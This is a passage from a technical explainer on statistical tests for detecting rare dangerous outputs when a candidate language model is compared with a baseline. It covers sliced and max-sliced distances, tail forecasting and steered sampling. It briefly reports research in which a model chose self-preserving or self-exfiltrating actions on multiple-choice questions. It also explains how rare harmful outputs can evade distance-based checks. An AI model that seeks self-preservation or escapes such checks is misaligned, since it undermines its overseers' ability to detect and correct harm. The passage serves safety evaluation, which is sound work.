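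A permutation test would not let the full Wasserstein distance detect the dangerous outputs either. The test could reveal them only if the distance fell when shuffling divided them between the two groups, which would allow them to be paired with each other. Two ordinary outputs are typically 45.3 apart, and a dangerous output is typically 46.3 from an ordinary one. Pairing dangerous outputs with each other lowers the squared distance by about 100 for each dangerous output. Choosing a close partner from thousands of ordinary outputs lowers it by roughly 200, because some vectors happen to point in similar directions. Pairing dangerous outputs together therefore does little to reduce the distance, which barely depends on which group they are in.

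The table compares the true W_1 with the value expected by chance between two samples of 5,000 baseline outputs, with its standard deviation where one is given.

| Comparison | True W_1 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 dimensions | 0.01 | More than 40 |
| Slice in the direction of m | 0.01 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Typical slice | 0.00025 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Average over all slices | 0.00025 | 0.026 ± 0.00024 |

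Three effects produce these numbers. First, averaging over outputs turns a displacement of 10 into a distance of 0.01, because 999 outputs in 1,000 do not move. This affects the full distance as much as the sliced one. Second, averaging over slices reduces 0.01 to 0.00025. Third, finite samples add the chance distances in the last column, which are much larger for the full distance. Using the full distance instead avoids the reduction from slicing, but it increases the sampling noise by much more than it increases the signal.

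The second row shows that finding the best direction is not enough if the evaluator still uses W_1. The dangerous outputs stand out clearly on that slice, but W_1 averages over all 5,000 outputs, so it changes by about as much as it would by chance.

### What published tests have detected

Published tests of sliced distances on mixtures have used much larger shares. The smallest share in the studies discussed so far is 1%, for the face photographs in the evaluation of MIND. The share in the handwritten-digit mixture was 15%.

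Tran and Schreuder's power guarantee, which is loose in any case, does not cover shares this small. If all outputs lie in a ball of radius D, contamination with a share ε changes SW_p^p by at most ε(2D)^p. For 80% power, the proof requires SW_p^p to exceed a sum that includes (2D)^p · √(log(40)/n), which is 0.027(2D)^p for 5,000 outputs. The guarantee therefore does not apply to shares below 2.7%, however far the dangerous outputs lie from the rest and however many slices the evaluator uses.

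Tests based on the full distance have mostly been tried on easier problems. *Multivariate goodness-of-Fit tests based on Wasserstein distance* (2020) compared samples in the plane with a known mixture of two normal clusters whose centres were 3 apart. The clusters started with equal weights, which the experiment then varied. Tests based on W_1 and W_2 both had more power than an existing alternative, but the experiment used only two dimensions and two common clusters, so an evaluator can learn little from it about rare outputs.

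Statisticians have studied much smaller shares for single scores. *Detecting Weak Distribution Shifts via Displacement Interpolation* (2023) describes work in which the share ε shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In 2004, David Donoho and Jiashun Jin analysed a statistic for this problem called higher criticism. For each threshold, it takes the number of outputs beyond the threshold, subtracts the number expected, and divides by the standard deviation of that count. A few unexpected outputs far out in the tail can then count as much as hundreds near the centre, whereas W_1 does not give them this extra weight.

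Their theory also says how far the rare scores must lie from the others. Suppose ordinary scores are standard normal and rare ones are normal with mean μ and variance 1. If ε = n^(−b), with b between 3/4 and 1, large samples allow detection when μ is greater than

√(2 log n) · (1 − √(1 − b))

For ε = 0.001 and n = 5,000, b is 0.81 and the boundary is about 2.3 standard deviations. The dangerous outputs in the example are at 10 standard deviations in the direction of m, far beyond the boundary, but at only 0.31 on a typical slice. So the sample contains enough information to detect them, but an evaluator who looks only at typical slices won't.

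### When the sample contains no dangerous output

At a lower rate, the sample may contain no dangerous outputs. If ε = 0.00001, the probability that 5,000 outputs include none is (1 − 0.00001)^5,000, or about 95%. In that case, no distance, classifier or human reader could distinguish the two models from the sample.

An evaluator who checks all n outputs and finds none dangerous can still place an upper limit on ε, the rate of dangerous outputs. The probability of finding none is about e^(−nε), which falls to 5% when nε = 3, so the 95% upper limit on ε is about 3/n. For 5,000 outputs, the limit is 0.0006, or 600 dangerous outputs per million. Lowering it to 0.00001 takes 300,000 outputs, none of them dangerous.

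This calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises a dangerous output on sight, so a single one is enough. A distance only measures how much two samples differ, so detection usually requires several dangerous outputs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer shows a particular behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses on the first attempt may still have a 0.0001 probability of producing harmful instructions. If a deployed model receives 100,000 prompts, each with an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

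Their method, called the Gumbel-tail method, forecasts the highest probability that a large deployment will contain:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above each value of ψ.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n prompts.

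The line implies that −log p for the riskiest prompt follows a power law in n. Suppose −log p is 12 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 9 for the riskiest of 1,000. It falls by a quarter for every tenfold increase in n, so it should be about 5.1 for the riskiest of 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.000006, 0.0001 and 0.006. Even if the riskiest prompt in a small test hardly ever works, the riskiest in a much larger set can work more than once in 200 attempts.

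Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. However, some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

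The method gets past the 3/n limit by assuming that the trend among the top ten prompts continues. It also assumes that test prompts resemble those in deployment. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's own token probabilities, which outside evaluators may not have. Evaluators must also specify the behaviour in advance. A distance between outputs doesn't require this, but it has no comparable way of extrapolating to cases missing from the sample.

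### Extreme values and the exponent p

A dangerous output can also be extreme along one direction, for example by having a very high toxicity score. The exponent p determines how much such values affect the distance.

If every baseline score is 0 and the candidate gives a share ε of its outputs the score D, then

W_p = ε^(1/p) · D

If one output in a thousand changes its score by 10 (ε = 0.001, D = 10), W_1 is 0.01, W_2 is 0.32 and W_4 is 1.8. Raising every score by 0.01 instead would give a distance of 0.01 for every p. W_1 is therefore the same for both changes, while W_2 is about 32 times as large for the rare one.

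In the direction of m, the five dangerous outputs cannot be distinguished from chance variation with p = 1. With p = 2, the squared distance on that slice is about 0.045, compared with a null level of 0.0013. But having only five dangerous outputs limits how certain the permutation test's result can be. A random shuffle puts all five in the same group one time in 16, and such shuffles give distances about as large as the original, so the p-value can be anywhere up to about 6%. With only three dangerous outputs, it could be as high as 25%.

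A larger p also makes the distance more sensitive to harmless outliers. Suppose one activation in 5,000 has the value 1,000 because of a numerical quirk that affects both models equally often. It adds about 0.2 to W_1 but 200 to W_2², which is enough to hide any other differences between the models. The distance is about the same whichever group contains the outlier, so a test that shuffles the labels can't detect those differences.

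W_p is guaranteed to be finite only if both distributions have a finite p-th moment (the average of |x|^p). Estimating it reliably requires more, because the sample average of |x|^p has a finite standard error only if the 2p-th moment is finite. If the probability of a value above t falls like t^(−3), W_2 is finite, but the sample average of x² has infinite variance and can jump whenever a new extreme value is sampled. Bounded scores and embeddings of length 1 avoid this problem, but activations with a few enormous entries may not.

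Statisticians usually regard this sensitivity as a defect. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024), in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, point out that moving even a tiny share of the mass can make W_p arbitrarily large if it moves far enough. They use partial transport, which matches only a share 1 − ε of the mass and leaves out whichever share ε lowers the distance most. This distance is zero for any two distributions that differ in at most a share ε. That is useful when outliers are recording errors, but it would remove the outputs that a safety evaluator is looking for. Trimming outliers before computing an ordinary distance has a similar effect.

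Nietert and colleagues earlier compared how much contamination can change the sliced and full distances. If a distribution's standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, both before and after a share ε of its mass is altered, the max-sliced W_1 can change by an amount of order σ√ε. The average-sliced W_1 can change by no more than that. The full W_1 can change by √d times as much as the max-sliced W_1, where d is the dimension.

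One of their test distributions shows where the extra factor comes from. It puts probability 1 − ε at the origin and spreads the rest over a sphere of radius √(d/ε), which makes the variance 1 in every direction. For d = 1,024 and ε = 0.001, the radius is about 1,012. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a point mass at the origin is 1.01 in the full space but 0.025 on an average slice. The ratio of 40 is the usual shrinkage with dimension, which an evaluator can correct by multiplying by a constant, so it is not evidence that the full distance would detect rare outputs better in a sample.

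### Extremes in several scores at once

Comparing scores one at a time cannot detect a change in how often several of them are extreme together, as the corner example showed for two yes-or-no features. Slices that combine scores might detect it.

Extreme-value theory studies this for heavy-tailed data, where the probability of a vector longer than t falls roughly like t^(−β), with tail index β. If the distribution also keeps the same shape at all large scales, apart from a constant factor, it is called regularly varying. The angular measure, which is the distribution of directions among the longest vectors, then describes the pattern of joint extremes. *Clustering extremal dependence structures via Wasserstein distances between angular measures* (2026) represents these directions as points in a simplex, which for two scores is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The mass collects near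 the ends if only one score is extreme at a time, and near the middle if both are extreme together.

The tail index of a slice cannot distinguish these patterns. *Stable limits of martingale transforms* notes that every linear combination of the components has the same index as the whole vector. But the number of extreme values on a slice can differ between them. Suppose that, in both patterns, each of two non-negative scores exceeds a high threshold t with probability c/t², so the patterns look the same on each axis. In the direction halfway between the axes, the projection exceeds t with probability c/t² if the scores are extreme separately, and 2c/t² if they are always extreme together.

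All the slices together determine a distribution (the Cramér–Wold theorem), but the tails of the slices do not always determine its tail. Basrak and colleagues proved that they do if β is not a whole number, and Hult and Lindskog found a counterexample for whole numbers; *A Cramér–Wold device for infinite divisibility of Z^d-valued distributions* (2020) summarises both results. Boman and Lindskog (2008) showed in *Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems* that the tails of the slices are sufficient for any β if the values are all non-negative, as most behaviour scores are.

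If β is not a whole number, two joint tails that give the same tail on every slice must be identical. This follows from the Fourier transform. When the tails match on every slice, their difference projects to zero everywhere on each line except at the origin. The Fourier transform of something concentrated at one point is a polynomial, and the terms of a polynomial scale with whole-number powers. The difference between the tails has to scale with the power β, so it must be zero unless β is a whole number.

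We can build a simple counterexample from functions that Boman and Lindskog use. Let r be a vector's length and φ its angle in the plane, and consider the two densities

(1 + cos 4φ)/(πr⁴) and (1 − cos 4φ)/(πr⁴), for r > 1.

Both distributions have β = 2, but the first has its extremes along the axes, where one value is large and the other is small, while the second has them along the diagonals, where both are large. For every direction and every t ≥ 1, the probability that the projection exceeds t is 1/(4t²) in both cases, so an evaluator who compared only the extreme values on each slice would find no difference. The ordinary sliced distance is still positive, because the slices differ between −1 and 1.

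The theorem for other values of β offers less protection than it seems to. If we change r⁴ to r^4.1 in both densities and rescale them, β becomes 2.1 and the tails of the slices determine the joint tail. But the two distributions' probabilities of exceeding t still differ by less than 2% in every direction. That difference is too small to detect with 5,000 outputs, of which perhaps 50 count as extreme on a slice.

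This limitation applies more to activations and standardised scores, which can be positive or negative, than to raw behaviour scores. Bounded scores have no heavy tail, although high values of two bounded scores can still occur together. If there are only a few scores and none are negative, an evaluator could skip projection and compare the two models' angular measures with the full Wasserstein distance. *Clustering extremal dependence structures via Wasserstein distances between angular measures* uses that distance to group random vectors by their joint extremes. Comparing angular measures uses only the longest vectors, so ordinary outputs don't dilute the result. However, the sample is small, since the longest 1% of 5,000 outputs is only 50 vectors.

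## Changing the slices or the summary to find rare outputs

In the rare-output example, five of the candidate's 5,000 outputs are dangerous. They lie ten standard deviations from the rest in the direction m, but only 0.31 standard deviations away on a typical random slice in 1,024 dimensions. To find such outputs, an evaluator can choose better directions, give extreme values on each slice more weight, or sample the model where dangerous outputs are more common. Most of these methods work well only if the evaluator already knows something about the danger.

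### Searching for the most revealing direction

The max-sliced distance replaces the average over directions with the maximum:

Max-SW_p(P, Q) = max over θ of W_p(P_θ, Q_θ)

Drawing random directions and keeping the best one rarely comes close to this maximum. Of 1,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the one closest to m shifts the dangerous outputs by only about one standard deviation. Researchers therefore use gradient ascent. For p = 2 and samples of equal size, the steps are:

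1. Start with a random direction θ. Project and sort both samples, which pairs each baseline vector x_i with a candidate vector y_i.
2. Keep the pairs fixed and compute the gradient, (2/n) · Σ ⟨θ, x_i − y_i⟩(x_i − y_i). The squared distance grows fastest in this direction.
3. Move θ a small step along the gradient and rescale it to length 1.
4. Sort again with the new θ, and repeat until θ settles.

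Each round takes about twice as long as computing one slice. The distance can have many peaks as θ varies, and the method climbs whichever one is nearby. Nietert and colleagues prove that a version of the method gets close to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though halving the tolerated gradient can take 16 times as much computation. That point may not be the highest peak. They also describe a method that does find the highest peak, but the number of slices it evaluates grows exponentially with the dimension. An evaluator would instead restart the ascent from several directions and keep the largest result, which may still be below the true maximum.

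### The largest difference is often due to chance

A perfect search would not solve the problem, because it would also find the largest chance difference between the samples. In 1,024 dimensions, the means of two samples of 5,000 baseline outputs each are about 0.64 apart by chance. W_1 is at least 0.64 on the slice that points from one mean to the other, while the dangerous outputs produce a W_1 of 0.01 in the direction of m. The chance difference would stay above 0.01 until each sample reached about 20 million outputs.

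Using p = 2 narrows the gap, but the difference in means still contributes 0.41 to the squared distance, compared with 0.045 for the dangerous outputs along m. Even a single ordinary output can contribute more than the dangerous outputs do. In its own direction it projects to its full length, about 32, which adds about 0.16 to W_2². In 4,096 dimensions, chance differences in the means would contribute 1.6, more than the 1 that the best slice gives in the corner example, where half the outputs change.

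Boedihardjo (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error for p = 1. If no vector is longer than r, the expected max-sliced distance between a sample and its own distribution is at most a constant times r/√n. This removes the factor of d in Nietert and colleagues' earlier bound. If the distribution has mean zero, the expected distance is also at least

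E‖x‖ / (2√(2n))

The dimension does not appear in either bound, but it affects the length of the vectors. Standard normal vectors in 1,024 dimensions have an average length of about 32, so the lower bound is 0.16 for 5,000 outputs. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 would reduce the bound to 0.005 but would also shrink the effect of the dangerous outputs by the same factor.

For larger p, Boedihardjo's general upper bound shrinks only as n^(−1/(2p)). A distribution concentrated on two opposite points, like the yes-or-no refusal scores discussed earlier, attains this rate.

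Searching is much more promising in a low-dimensional space. If the embeddings varied in only 20 dimensions and m lay within those dimensions, the difference in means would contribute 0.008 to the largest W_2², well below 0.045. Even along the best of 1,000 random directions, the dangerous outputs would typically be shifted by more than six standard deviations. An evaluator can reduce the dimension before searching, but risks discarding the direction that reveals the dangerous outputs.

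### An honest test of a direction found in the data

An evaluator who finds a direction by searching the data cannot test it on the same data as if it had been fixed in advance. Suppose the two models are identical, and the evaluator picks the direction that joins the two sample means. If the evaluator shuffles the labels but keeps this direction, the original difference in means will be about 30 times the standard deviation of the shuffled differences, so the test will almost always give a false positive.

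One solution is to split the data, using half of each model's outputs to find the direction and the other half to test it. The permutation test is then valid and takes little compute, because the direction stays fixed. But when dangerous outputs are rare, splitting can leave too few of them for the test. If the sample contains five, nearly 20% of random splits leave at most one in the test half.

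The alternative is to repeat the whole search after every shuffle. *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2020) does this with 100 shuffles. All the outputs then contribute to both the search and the test, and the shuffled distances show how large a difference the search finds by chance. The test controls false alarms even if the search misses the largest difference, provided the evaluator follows the same procedure for every labelling. With 1,000 shuffles, however, the evaluator has to run the search 1,001 times. The threshold also rises to the level of the chance differences described above, so repeating the search does not make the test sensitive.

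### Favouring informative slices without choosing only one

The distributional sliced Wasserstein distance draws directions from a distribution σ that need not be uniform:

DSW_p(P, Q; σ)^p = E W_p(P_θ, Q_θ)^p, with θ drawn from σ

The evaluator can fix σ in advance or search for the σ that gives the largest value. Without a constraint, the search puts all the weight on the single best direction, which gives the max-sliced distance again. Nguyen describes two ways to prevent this. One penalises directions for pointing the same way. The other restricts σ to a standard family, such as the von Mises–Fisher distributions, which cluster around a central direction ξ with concentration κ, so the evaluator only has to search for ξ.

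The concentration κ needs to grow with the dimension. In 1,024 dimensions, κ must be about 680 for a typical slice to lie within 60° of ξ. If κ is much smaller, the slices are almost as uninformative as uniform ones, and if it is much larger, the method has the same difficulties as max-slicing.

Energy-based slicing avoids the search by giving more weight to slices with larger distances. If D_θ = W_p(P_θ, Q_θ)^p is the result on one slice, the energy-based distance is

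EBSW_p^p = E[D_θ · f(D_θ)] / E[f(D_θ)]

where θ is uniform and f is an increasing function, such as e^x or x^a plus a small constant. The cost is about the same as for ordinary slicing, because the evaluator can draw uniform directions and reweight the results.

Suppose three slices give squared distances of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01. Their ordinary average is 0.004. The weighted average is 0.0085 with f(x) = x, but only 0.00402 with f(x) = e^x, because e^x hardly varies over such small numbers. Distances are small in high dimensions, so exponential weighting may barely change the average unless the evaluator rescales the distances first.

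Reweighting also cannot add directions that the evaluator never drew. When the mean shifts by m, using f(x) = x raises the squared distance from ‖m‖²/d to 3‖m‖²/(d + 2), about a threefold increase, whereas slicing along m would increase it by a factor of d. The energy-based distance is also not guaranteed to satisfy the triangle inequality, so a developer cannot limit the total change by adding up the distances between successive updates.

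Tran and colleagues write that these variants need more computation, suffer from numerical instability and, in some cases, lose the properties of a true distance.

### Curved projections and planes

Generalized slicing replaces the linear projection ⟨θ, x⟩ with a non-linear function g(θ, x), such as a polynomial or a neural network, which can reveal a change in how features combine. In the corner example, using the product of the two features as g gives a W_2² of 2, the same as the full distance.

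The evaluator still has to find that product. With 4,096 coordinates, there are about 8.4 million products of two different coordinates, and a random quadratic projection mixes them all. The evaluator can use a neural network to search among them, but a more flexible function also finds larger differences that are due to chance. Some functions discard information. If g is the square of a linear projection, for example, the distance between a distribution concentrated at a point v and one concentrated at −v is zero.

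Projecting onto a few dimensions instead of one preserves more of the joint structure. Wang and colleagues maximise the Wasserstein distance over k-dimensional projections:

PW(P, Q) = max over A of W_1(AᵀP, AᵀQ)

where AᵀP is the distribution of Aᵀx and the k columns of A are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In the corner example, the best plane gives a W_1 of 1, while the best line gives 0.71. The improvement is modest because most of the benefit comes from finding the right features, and the best line already includes both.

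As k increases, the sampling error falls more slowly with the sample size n, at a rate of about n^(−1/k) when k is above 2. Wang and colleagues confirmed this slowdown with simulated data in 30 dimensions and recommended keeping k small. Unlike the average over random slices, the best projection shows which coordinates differ. Neither method helps with a difference spread thinly over many directions, as in the star of Gaussian pancakes.

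### Directions from what the evaluator already knows

An evaluator who suspects a particular danger can choose a direction before looking at the candidate's outputs. One option is the weight vector of a linear harm classifier, since the classifier's score is a projection onto that vector. A simpler option is the average embedding of known dangerous texts minus the average embedding of safe ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compute a direction this way from a model's activations in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, but they use it to change the model's behaviour, not to measure a distance.

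This takes few examples. In the rare-output example, the difference between the means of N dangerous and N safe texts is m plus noise of length about √(2d/N). The table shows how far each choice of direction separates the dangerous outputs from the rest.

| Direction | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Typical random direction | 0.31 |
| Closest to m of 1,000 random directions | 1.0 |
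| Difference of means, 20 examples of each kind | 7.0 |
| Difference of means, 100 examples of each kind | 9.1 |
| m itself | 10 |

Along m, the five dangerous outputs contribute the 0.045 to W_2² given earlier. This is roughly 35 times the null level, so they are now easy to see. The contribution would be 0.1 if this thousandth of the mass moved the full distance of 10, but sorting shortens the move by pairing the dangerous outputs with the baseline's highest values, which are already about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre.

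A convincing p-value still requires more baseline outputs, because with two samples of 5,000, too many shuffles put all five dangerous outputs in the same group. With 20,000 baseline outputs and 5,000 candidate outputs, only about one shuffle in 3,000 puts all five in the candidate's group. The baseline is often the model already in use, so its outputs may be easy to obtain.

The evaluator could also count outputs beyond a fixed threshold along m. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary outputs, the expected number more than five standard deviations out is only about 0.0014, so even one is worth examining.

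All these methods can miss dangers that nobody foresaw. If outputs become dangerous in a new way that shifts them at right angles to the classifier's direction, their projections do not change. Using classifiers for 20 kinds of harm widens the coverage but requires correcting for 20 tests, and the directions still depend on which harms the evaluator thought to label.

A compromise is to use the harm direction for a tenth of the slices and random directions for the rest. The dangerous outputs would then raise the average W_2² by about 0.0045, more than three times the null level, and the random slices would still respond to large, unexpected changes. This is a distributional sliced distance with σ fixed in advance, so it needs no search or data splitting.

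### Giving extreme values more weight

Once the direction is right, the evaluator can compare only the highest values on the slice. Restricting the quantile formula to the top share τ gives

T_p = ∫ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)|^p du, for u from 1 − τ to 1.

If p = 1 and τ = 0.001, dividing T_1 by τ gives the average gap between the models' five highest values. Along m, this gap is about 6.6, while chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.25, so T_1 detects the difference that ordinary W_1 misses on the same slice. The evaluator should choose τ in advance and include the lowest values too if the direction has no natural sign.

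Neither this restriction nor a larger p makes a random slice good at detecting rare dangerous outputs. On a typical slice, about seven of 5,000 ordinary outputs lie more than three standard deviations above the centre. Replacing five of the 5,000 with dangerous outputs raises that expected number by only 0.01. The highest values still come almost entirely from ordinary outputs that happen to point in the slice's direction.

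A report can also give the largest slice distances beside the average, which helps when a change is confined to a few directions and the dimension is low. With 1,000 slices, the largest distance will look like a real difference even if the models are identical. Testing each slice separately at a level of 5%/1,000 would correct for this, but no slice could be significant with fewer than 19,999 shuffles. It is easier to record the largest distance after each shuffle and compare the original maximum with these maxima. If the evaluator tests the average, the largest distance and the upper tail separately, each test should use a level of about 1.7% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

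Trimmed distances do the opposite, because they leave out the extreme quantiles. Trimming the top and bottom 0.1% of each slice would remove all five dangerous outputs along m and leave a distance close to the null level. Nietert and colleagues propose a method for contaminated data that filters out suspicious points before computing the distance. In their simulations, where 10% of the points came from a noise distribution, filtering kept the error of the max-sliced distance bounded as the dimension rose to 200. In a safety evaluation, however, the filtered points may be the dangerous outputs that the evaluation is meant to find.

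Reading the outputs that the filter removes could reveal large groups of outliers, but the filter would probably remove ordinary outputs before the five dangerous ones. Filters of this kind search for directions with unusually high variance. The five dangerous outputs raise the variance along m from 1 to only 1.1, whereas chance alone produces a direction with a sample variance of about 2.1.

### Sampling where danger is more likely

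Changing which outputs enter the sample can help more than changing the distance. Suppose that 1% of prompts concern dangerous chemistry and that all the dangerous outputs are answers to these prompts. Dangerous outputs make up 0.1% of the candidate's outputs overall but 10% of its answers to chemistry prompts. If the evaluator samples 5,000 answers to chemistry prompts from each model, about 500 of the candidate's will be dangerous. This 10% share is far above the 2.2% that the ordinary sliced test needed, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose special directions.

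The evaluator may also want the overall rate of dangerous outputs. If half the prompts are about chemistry, each answer to a chemistry prompt should have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other answer a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With 5,000 candidate outputs, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 6% of the rate, compared with 45% for ordinary sampling. The sliced distance can use the same weights, because the quantile formula allows unequal masses. But weighting dilutes the rare outputs as much as before, so it is better to test for a change within the risky prompts and then reweight to estimate how common it is.

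Angell and colleagues apply this idea to the answers to a single prompt. They steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, which makes harmful answers more common, and then correct for the steering. If q is the steered model's probability for an answer x, p is the original model's, and h(x) is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

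For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the steered one has a weight of 0.001. If it appears 100 times in 1,000 steered answers, the estimate is 100 · 0.001/1,000, or 0.0001.

Ordinary testing can badly understate such risks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, when it always chose the most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Their method generally matched this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights, and any mistakes by the automated judge that labels the answers carry over into the estimate.

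They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can alter the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. A paraphrase raised it to 19%. An estimate for one prompt therefore shows little about the risk from similar prompts.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts without access to the model's weights. They generate prompts from random vectors, keep the share p_0 that produces the most severe behaviour, generate variations on those, and repeat. If p_0 is 0.1 and the target behaviour appears in 20% of the prompts after three rounds, its estimated probability is 0.1³ · 0.2, or 0.0002. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers in 12 models, with as few as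 200 evaluations. The estimate depends on their artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against treating it as the rate in deployment. They studied only excessive length and repetition, not harmful content.

Other methods estimate how likely different rare events are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often random inputs make a particular token the model's most likely choice. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to generate rare outputs and estimate their probabilities.

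### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Targeted sampling needs prompts that produce the behaviour at least occasionally. The Gumbel-tail method, which Jones and colleagues published in February 2025, instead extrapolates from prompts that are still very unlikely to produce it. The method fits a line to the ten highest elicitation scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

The line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability of a score above x is

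1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

which is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β) when x is large. Its logarithm is therefore almost a straight line, ax + b with a negative slope a. Setting this equal to log(1/n) gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Q(n) is used to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each prompt once. The table gives the average forecast errors for requests about dangerous substances in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

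| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The advantage is greatest for behaviour frequency, where a small error in the tail causes a large error in the number of prompts that cross the threshold. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 also reduced the average error for worst-query risk by 0.68 powers of ten.

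Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled many answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Its forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, but they extended to at most 10,000 prompts, and the elicitation probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples.

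Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to a model that acts freely. In a third application, they used the forecasts to choose the better of two models for generating attacks. The choice was correct 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when it made a difference of more than a hundredfold.

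The test deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets, but a real deployment may be millions of times larger. The assumption that test prompts resemble those in deployment also fails if attackers adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues provide more realistic elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. They used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This supports combining the two methods but barely tests long-range extrapolation, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first.

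Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem. They measured the probability that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

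They identify two assumptions behind the forecast that can fail. The logarithm of the tail may curve instead of continuing in a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test set may also lack a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the others, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment with ten billion will include about 100. Measuring the elicitation probabilities of the test prompts more accurately would not reveal the missing kind.

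Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risks continue the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. But training against the forecast makes the forecast less independent evidence, so an evaluator would need to check it on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

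A forecast estimates how likely one model is to show a named behaviour, while the distance measures how much two models differ and requires no named behaviour. If a dangerous baseline and its candidate are identical, the distance is zero but the forecast risk is high for both. An update that only makes the answers longer may produce a large distance without changing the forecast. An evaluator can read the outputs behind a large distance to identify a new behaviour, then forecast how often it will occur.

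### Matching the statistic to the danger

The choice of statistic depends mainly on how common the danger is and how much the evaluator knows about it.

| Suspected danger | Suitable statistic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The average behaviour has shifted | Difference between the mean vectors | Misses changes of shape |
| A few per cent or more of outputs have changed in an unknown way | Ordinary sliced distance with a permutation test | Dilutes rarer changes and changes in how features combine |
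| A change lies along one unknown direction in a few dimensions | Max-sliced distance, with a new search after every shuffle | Finds chance differences in high dimensions |
| Known features occur together more often | Product of the features, or the full distance on a few scores | Requires naming the features |
| Rare outputs of a known kind | Upper quantiles or a count along a harm direction, with a large baseline sample | Misses other kinds of harm |
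| Rare outputs that follow a known kind of prompt | Sliced distance within those prompts | Misses other prompts |
| A rare harmful answer to a particular prompt | Sampling from a steered model, with reweighting | Requires the model's weights and a reliable judge |
| A named behaviour too rare to appear in the sample | Forecast from elicitation probabilities | Too low if the test lacks the riskiest kind of prompt |
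| Rare outputs of an unknown kind in high dimensions | None of these is reliable with 5,000 outputs | Needs far more outputs or new knowledge of the danger |
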